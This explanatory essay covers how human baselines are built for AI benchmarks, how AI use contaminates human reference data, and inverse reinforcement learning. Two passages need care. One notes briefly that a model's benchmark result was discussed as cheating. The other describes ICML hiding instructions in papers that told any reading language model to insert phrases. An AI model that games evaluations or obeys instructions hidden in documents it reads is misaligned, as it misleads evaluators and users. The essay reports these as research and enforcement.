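The human baseline in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, came from people with a PhD in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python experience. They had up to five hours per task and weren't allowed to use AI, which the researchers checked by reviewing screenshots and comparing their answers with those of AI models. They earned $200 per finished task however long it took, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

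Most benchmark reports give little detail about human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist based partly on how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. It found that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many baselines used too few people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five people has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is enough to reverse many claims of superhuman performance.

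Another problem was that people and AI systems were doing different tasks. For example, a loan officer might have to read a scanned form while the AI gets the same information as clean text, so the officer's score partly measures eyesight and patience.

Reporting standards address this by asking how human performance was measured. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if it reports human performance and explains how the researchers measured it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. It warns that a badly run human test can set the baseline too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. The same mistake in an advertisement would make the model look more useful than it is.

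### Ordinary adults or specialists

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI systems with a much broader human sample, one that is demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. The evaluator would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory, attention and social cognition.

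Percentiles show where a system falls in the whole range of human performance, so evaluators don't have to choose between average and best as the bar. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

The broad sample suits abilities that nearly all adults use but works badly for specialized jobs. A sample of 1,000 adults would probably not include a radiologist, so a system could beat 99% of them at reading chest scans and still be worse than any radiologist. But a test against radiologists can't show whether the system lacks an ability that most people have. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system meant for a particular job also needs testing on that job.

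### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took people from one second to 30 hours. For example, spotting which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The study used over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

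A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as two hours. The researchers then look at how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its *time horizon* is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With logarithms to base 2, the model is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

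where h is the horizon, t is the task's length and β measures how steeply success falls. Take an AI with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 23%. On a 30-minute task it is 77%. To reach 80%, the task has to take about 24 minutes, a fifth of the horizon. This is typical of the models in the study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

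According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

The horizon depends heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A fix that takes a contractor three hours might therefore take a maintainer 10 to 36 minutes. The AI agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers', and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer.

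The task times also exclude failed attempts, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 tasks without a human baseline, the researchers estimated the time themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically slow or fast by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the *doubling time*, how long it takes for the horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any one model's horizon, unless METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

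Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not add equal difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

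### When tasks outgrow the people

The models METR tested soon became too good for its tasks. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. Small choices in the analysis also mattered more. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

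METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Just five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses that case under the heading of cheating by the model.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

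Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Data from inside AI companies give another reason not to apply the horizons to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index. But a large gap isn't surprising, since staff know their projects and much of their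 work has no automatic check.

### Beating the best of three experts

TasteVal, the test of experiment design on which Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts, sets a higher bar than METR. Sherburn and a colleague had at least two of their 24 experts attempt each task and took the best attempt as the baseline. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same budget as the models, up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments.

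The best of several attempts partly reflects luck. If three equally skilled people attempt a task and their scores are normally distributed, the best score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A model's result is instead the average of six attempts per task, so the comparison favors the experts, which makes Claude Opus 5.5's win more impressive. Still, results from two or three people per task can't show how well the best researchers in the world would do.

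The score is a ratio of computing times. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The 95% range around Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. If a model's multipliers were 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30, their geometric mean (the eighth root of their product) would be 2.0. Dropping the model's best task would lower the mean to 1.4, and dropping its worst would raise it to 2.8. The data support the claim that Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, but it could plausibly be only slightly better or as much as four times better.

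An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, including computing, and an expert's cost $9,123, so the model might have done even better with the same budget. An expert with an AI assistant might also have done better, and is a more realistic competitor for many jobs.

Comparing the models with the experts also helps readers interpret the models' weaknesses. An AI grader examined 540 submissions from models and found no component that was new to the research literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either. Most people and most of the stronger models combined known methods. Without the experts' submissions for comparison, the result would suggest that the models seriously lacked originality.

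In a further experiment, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts always knew the scoring method, and their results would probably have fallen too without it, so the 0.54 doesn't mean that the model did half as well as people would have under the same conditions.

### Counting moves in an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 gives players a set of small games without telling them the rules or the goal. Its makers tested about 500 members of the public, who earned $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. This baseline leaves out anyone who didn't finish, so on levels that many people failed, it is a higher bar than the typical participant's performance.

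ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's best overall score was 99.9% in that setup and 62.7% in the standard one, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The gap was larger at the "low" reasoning setting, where the scores were 98.0% and 17.5%.

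Neither setup exactly matches the human test. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting the model keep its reasoning seems fair. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them get the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now reports both. It also tried letting Astra write and run code, but doesn't treat that result as a fair comparison with people, who had no such tools.

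Cost comparisons also depend on what the evaluator counts. ARC Prize's human participants cost about $12.78 each per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. The larger figure is more relevant to an employer, who would have to pay for a person's time.

### Comparing finished work

Work in many jobs can't be scored with a single number, so evaluators ask professionals which piece of work is better. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work along with their finished documents. Other professionals in the same occupation compared those documents with AI work without knowing which was which. At launch, the graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's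 in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

Counting ties in the model's favor makes it look stronger. If a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, then it and the professional are each "as good as or better than" the other 60% of the time. A model that scores 70.9% on this measure has clearly done well, since it lost only 29.1% of comparisons, but its share of outright wins is a better measure of whether it is ahead of the professional.

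GDPval's tasks also come with most of the information needed to do them. Employers may judge AI more harshly on tasks from their own organizations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. It also compared AI with physicians who could see and edit an AI's answers. On average, the physicians' edits improved the scores of answers from models from around September 2024, but not from April 2025 models.

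This suggests that, by this measure, a physician's review no longer added much. That is more useful for a hospital to know than that a model beats an unaided physician. But physicians don't usually write long chat replies, and an edit that one physician considers an improvement can lose points under another's criteria. The automated grading is also hard to check in full. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) points out that HealthBench validated its grader criterion by criterion only for 34 shared criteria, not for the tens of thousands written for particular conversations.

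### After the bar is passed

Once an AI system has beaten a human baseline, the baseline can't show how much further the system has improved. After a model passes the expert's best score, TasteVal's basic multiplier no longer rises with better results and depends only on how quickly the model reached that score. Sherburn's team therefore compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converts the result into human units, so the figure of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is partly a comparison between two AI models.

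Human baselines also get more expensive as tasks get longer. If METR wanted five timed attempts at each of 20 40-hour tasks, it would need 4,000 hours of skilled work, more than all the attempts in its 2025 study combined. Tasks that no person can do can't be given a baseline this way, because there is no human completion time to measure.

Comparing AI with a human baseline it has already passed can still correct a wrong belief about what AI can't do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. Astra's results contradicted this, but the contradiction wouldn't have shown up in a score that recorded only whether it finished each game. The baseline also gives an employer a rough idea of what the system could replace. But beating people doesn't show that the system is good enough, because the people may not have been good enough themselves.

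### Doing without a baseline

Poeltl and colleagues deliberately report no human baseline for MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets. They grade each spreadsheet on up to 126 criteria, such as whether its formulas are easy to audit. To pass, an agent must get every final calculation right and violate only a few of the other criteria. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

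They argue that the standard should come from the work itself, not from how often some group of people meets it. A bridge has to carry its load, however many engineers would have got the design wrong. They also say that a human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, and that there is no natural choice for these conditions. A reliable baseline would need several qualified people per task, and the hardest task might take a person up to 33 hours. Instead of measuring a human baseline, they estimate how long each task would take a person and how much expertise it needs.

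The bank's eight rows show that choosing conditions is a real problem. But a fixed standard involves choices too. Finance experts decided which criteria to include, how important each one is and how many violations to allow. For example, an agent can violate two "highly important" criteria but not three. The researchers chose these limits partly so that a perfect spreadsheet would pass about 95% of the time despite the AI grader's mistakes. STREAM asks developers who have no human baseline to justify the comparison they use instead, and those who use a fixed standard should justify it too.

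Poeltl and colleagues offer some justification for this standard. The criteria draw on published modeling codes, experts produced correct solutions to every task, and some agents pass. This shows that the standard is possible to meet, but not that working professionals usually meet it. One task asks 130 questions, and a single wrong answer fails the whole spreadsheet. A modeler who got each answer right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 130 right only 27% of the time. Real errors tend to come in groups, because one bad formula affects many answers, so the chance would probably be higher.

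The missing baseline matters most for the claim that agents fall far short of professional work. The best agent's 16% is a poor result if experienced modelers would pass 80% of the tasks under normal deadlines. If they would pass only 10%, the agent is already ahead of them, and the standard describes what firms want more than what they get. Asking three modelers to do ten of the tasks could distinguish between these two cases, though it wouldn't produce a precise baseline.

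## When AI has already shaped the human record

Human answers are an independent check on an AI system only if people reached them without its help. At the bank, a loan officer might paste a file into a chatbot and record its answer. The bank's own software might show its recommendation before the officer decides. After two years with that software, the officer might judge files differently even when it is switched off. The bank's records would list all of these decisions under the officer's name.

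### Paid answers that came from a chatbot

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated how often paid workers were handing in AI text (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar for each medical paper abstract they summarized. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

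An AI-text detector, trained on 128 summaries people had written for an earlier study and 320 written by ChatGPT, flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, 15 of them (33% of the total) with at least 98% confidence. Workers had typed five of the new summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. The earlier study had measured how information gets lost when people summarize, which researchers can't measure from AI-written summaries.

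Later estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected AI use in over 80% of responses from Mechanical Turk but under 10% from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research.

Some survey responses may involve no person. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that AI could complete online surveys by itself, but a later study found little sign of this. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the company's detection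 tool.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with those users' 712,930 submissions on Prolific. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. Surveys of workers give much higher figures, partly because they count everyone who uses AI, however rarely, rather than the submissions it contributed to. In 2024, about a third of Prolific respondents said they used AI for open-ended answers, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

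The 1% may be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It is also an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, so an evaluator who pays people to write long explanations should expect more AI use than one who asks for their favorite color. Workers also risked little by breaking the rules. In 60 submissions, workers used AI despite instructions that clearly prohibited it, and they were paid for all 60.

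### AI-written reviews

Expert reviewers use AI too. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that about 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference were fully AI-generated and more than half involved some AI. Pangram sells the detector that produced these figures, but when it ran the detector on reviews from 2022, the detector classed none as fully AI-generated.

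As *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out, many reviews probably combine a person's judgment with an AI's wording, and those could still serve as a human reference. However, Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over the judgment to AI as well. Alternatively, reviewers who use AI may already be more generous.

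A randomized experiment at another conference, ICML 2026, helps to separate these explanations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules for reviewers. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organizers moved a randomly chosen tenth to the ban.

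The ban was hard to enforce. Pangram's detector classed only 52% of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser rule. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Both estimates are uncertain because detectors often flag reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished, and the survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught.

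The choice of rule barely affected the results. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. But the experiment compared two rules, not reviews with and without AI. Among these papers, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews from 37% to 59%. If AI involvement added 0.2 points to a review's score, changing 22% of the reviews would move the average by 0.04, which is too little for the experiment to rule out.

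AI-written reviews are a particular problem for evaluations of AI reviewers. In the test on ICLR 2027 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking matched the average of two reviewers better than a third reviewer's did. If AI wrote some of the reviews in that average, Claude's lead over the third reviewer may come partly from the tendency of AI reviewers to agree with each other.

### Deferring to the answer on the screen

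*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly weighing other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, the students in the knee X-ray study changed many of their answers after seeing an assistant's.

Suppose loan officers see the AI's recommendation on every file. They accept it without further thought on 30% of files and decide the rest for themselves, agreeing with the AI 80% of the time. The measured agreement is

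0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86

If the 30% are typical files, the AI would have agreed with officers who hadn't seen its answers 80% of the time. The gap is larger if officers defer mainly on hard files. If they would have independently agreed with the AI on only 60% of those files, the overall independent agreement is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 74%, and the record overstates it by 12 points.

To see where the extra points can come from, suppose the officers are always right when they decide for themselves and the AI is right 80% of the time. On 100 typical files, they defer to the AI on 30, and it is wrong on 6 of those. The record now contains those six errors, and each is scored as a correct answer for the AI. A rival system that is also right 80% of the time, but makes independent errors, matches 80% of the 94 correct decisions and 20% of the 6 wrong ones. It scores 76.4%, almost ten points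 less than the bank's current system. A bank that used this record to choose between the two would keep its current supplier, even though the systems are equally accurate.

If the AI is better than the officers on some kinds of loan, the bank makes better decisions when officers defer to it on those loans, but those decisions still can't be used to check the AI.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

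In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how this rate changed at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021.

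The centers then used the AI on some days and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

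The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They then did almost twice as many of the kind of examination studied as before. Detection might have fallen because the doctors were busier or the patients had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

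With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so the patients or working conditions may have changed, or the doctors may have become less careful in general.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. After only three months, reduced attention seems a more plausible explanation than lost skill, and it might be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

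If the effect is real, it also changes how good the AI looks. The doctors' detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was 2.9 points higher than their unassisted rate at the time, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before AI was introduced. Randomized trials make the first comparison, and a review of 20 trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may come from doctors doing worse than usual when the AI is off. That would only apply to trials whose doctors were already used to AI.

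### When predictions change the outcomes

An evaluator who distrusts human decisions can score a lending system against repayment instead, but the system may have influenced repayment too. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a lender charges more interest to people its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. This is *performative prediction*, in which using a model changes the data it later has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits the mathematical theory to Perdomo and colleagues (2020). Similarly, doctors who stop treatment because they expect a patient to die can make their prediction come true.

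Suppose 4% of a town's taxi drivers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. Each extra 10 points of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add 6 points to their default rate:

actual default rate = 4% + 0.6 × predicted default rate

The first model predicts 20%, and each year the bank retrains it on the latest results.

| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
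|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% |

At the end, the prediction is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it looks optimal on the data it helped to create. Yet if the model had predicted 0%, only 4% of the drivers would have defaulted, and its prediction error, measured by the Brier score, would have been 0.04 instead of 0.09.

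In the bank's records, 10% of drivers defaulted, so a rival model's prediction of 5% would look far too low. But if the bank used that model to set interest rates, only 7% would default. The bank can't learn this from its records, because every driver in them paid the high rate. It would have to offer some drivers a lower rate to find out.

### Keeping some answers independent

If officers record a decision before they see the AI's, the bank gets an independent answer and can also see how often they change it afterward. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (Zou and Thakkar, 2025) describes the same order at the 2025 ICLR conference, where reviewers wrote their reviews before an AI tool offered optional feedback. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, so an evaluator who wanted human judgments would need the first versions.

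The main drawback is the time it takes, because the officer has to work through every file, even those the AI could have handled. The method also can't be used with a tool that has to act first, such as one that decides which chest scan a radiologist reads next. People may look less carefully if they know an AI will check their work, as the mammogram readers apparently did. Someone who has relied on AI for years may also give a worse first answer than they once would have.

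The bank could instead have staff decide a random sample of files without the AI. If the true agreement is about 80%, measuring it to within 4 percentage points takes about 400 cases. In a hospital, withholding the AI could harm patients. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, about 12 of 400 patients would go home with a growth that the AI would have helped to find.

The sample also has to be kept free of AI. The Polish centers could do this by switching off a machine, but a conference has no such control over its reviewers' chatbots. In the papers it sent out under the ban, ICML hid instructions telling any language model that read them to include two phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and that the conference rejected 497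 papers as a result. Those reviews were about 1.5% of the total under the ban, far fewer than the survey and the detector suggest. The method mostly caught people who gave the whole paper to an AI and pasted its answer into the form.

When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk to make AI harder to use, AI use fell, but so did the quality of the answers. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI seemed to work, since the researchers detected no AI use among the 50 people they asked.

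Evaluators can also record how each label was made, including whether the person saw an AI's answer, which version of the AI gave it, and what the person thought before seeing it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the AAAI-26 conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly identified AI review. Anyone who wants only the official human reviews can exclude the AI review, although some of the human reviews may contain undisclosed AI text.

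Disclosure rules depend on honesty. In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use but also ran two detectors, whose accuracy its organizers called "far from perfect." Detectors that look for AI writing can't help with a yes/no loan decision, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included restricted answers, such as choices and ratings. Recording keystrokes gives better evidence but requires monitoring people as they work. A platform could also exclude the heaviest AI users, if it could identify them. Excluding the top 5% of workers would have reduced the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

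Records from before ChatGPT are free of most of these problems and cost little to store. Veselovsky and colleagues needed old human summaries to train their detector, and Pangram needed old reviews to test its own. But the work people do changes over time. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, so its older reviews cover different research and come from a much smaller group of people. A bank's decisions from 2021 reflect that year's interest rates, wages and lending rules. If old records are public, the answers may also be in newer AI models' training data, as happened with SWE-bench.

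The bank could check whether its old decisions still apply by asking current officers to decide a sample of the same files without AI. If their answers matched the old ones, the bank could use the old record with more confidence. If they didn't, the bank would have to find out whether its standards had changed or the officers had become worse at deciding without AI.

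## What past choices can and cannot show about human values

An AI system that drives someone's car or runs their household will face situations in which nobody has made a decision it could copy. Some researchers therefore try to infer from people's past choices what they want, so that an AI can pursue the same goals in new situations and an evaluator can judge how well it does so. This inference depends on assumptions about how people choose, and the choices themselves can't confirm those assumptions.

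### Working backward from choices to goals

The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which scores how good each result is, and the system learns behavior that earns a high total. The inverse method infers the reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they thought that a reward function often describes behavior much more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation.

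The method has three steps:

1. Record what people chose and what else they could have chosen.
2. Assume a rule for how people turn goals into choices.
3. Find the goals that make the recorded choices most likely under that rule.

The most common rule is that people usually pick the better option but make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. If options A and B have values V(A) and V(B), the chance of choosing A is

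P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Suppose a driver can take a short road past a school, which the driver values at 1, or a longer road around it, valued at 2. If the chance of choosing a road is proportional to e raised to its value, the driver takes the longer road with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73%. If the values differed by 3 instead of 1, the probability would be 95%. An evaluator works backward from the choices, so if a driver took the longer road on 73 of 100 mornings, the evaluator infers that the driver probably values it more by ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

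If a driver slows down every morning near a school with speed bumps, that choice doesn't show whether the driver worries about children or just hates speed bumps. The driver's choices on other roads could show which it is. If the reason is worry about children, an AI could then drive carefully near schools in a town the driver has never visited.

More data doesn't help if the assumed rule is wrong. Suppose the driver means to take the longer road every day but turns toward the school out of habit on 60 mornings out of 100. The formula treats mistakes as random, so an evaluator using it would infer that the driver prefers the school road by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4. A thousand more mornings like these would make the evaluator more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

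### Three drivers who behave identically

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without assuming any rule. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that turns goals into actions, including biases and bad habits. Any planner and reward function that together produce the person's behavior are a possible explanation of it.

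Take a driver who always goes the long way around the school. At least three explanations fit:

- The driver is rational and wants to keep children safe (goals R).
- The driver wants to endanger children (goals −R) but is perfectly perverse, and always picks the option that serves this wish worst.
- The driver's actions ignore goals altogether, and would be the same whatever the driver wanted.

All three predict the same behavior on every future morning, so watching longer can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains. Any goals fit the behavior if the planner is strange enough.

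An AI trying to help would avoid schools if it acted on the first explanation and go to them if it acted on the second.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does is a million characters long. A full explanation has to reproduce the same behavior, so it can't be much shorter. Adding "and this person has no goals" to that program might take 20 characters, and adding "this person is rational and wants to do exactly these things" might take about as many.

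A realistic explanation needs more detail because it has to separate goals from biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that calls this a bias has to specify how much of each price came from the bias and how much from liking chocolate. If that sort of detail takes 10,000 characters, a preference for simplicity favors the empty explanations over the realistic one. It also can't do much to separate the realistic explanation from its opposite, which reverses both the goals and the planner and is almost exactly as simple because it adds only two minus signs.

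The argument has to assume an ordinary programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so any particular judgment of what is rational contains information that isn't in the behavior.

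The paper also answers some proposed ways around the result. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the empty explanations. Requiring the goals and the planner to be about equally complex would rule them out, but someone could then use one empty explanation for half of all situations and a different one for the rest.

### The assumptions that do the work

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One plausible assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the perverse driver. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating raters' accuracy needs a similar assumption.

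Perverse drivers are therefore a minor worry in practice. Telling a bias from a preference is much harder. Someone who orders dessert every night after resolving not to may have a weak will, or may never have meant the resolution.

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. She wants the money if she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, but she wants to flatter Bob if she ignored the cards and guessed from his confidence that she would probably lose. Even an observer who looked inside Alice's head would still have to know which brain activity was about the cards and which was about Bob.

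Later work has mostly made the assumed rule more realistic. Earlier methods generally assumed people's behavior stays fixed over time, while *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies people whose foresight varies with the situation. These refinements matter because a wrong rule can go unnoticed. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

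Beliefs add another unknown. The driver may avoid the school road only because they mistakenly believe it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions are possible given uncertainty about an agent's beliefs, without trying to settle on one account of them.

### An intact vase as evidence

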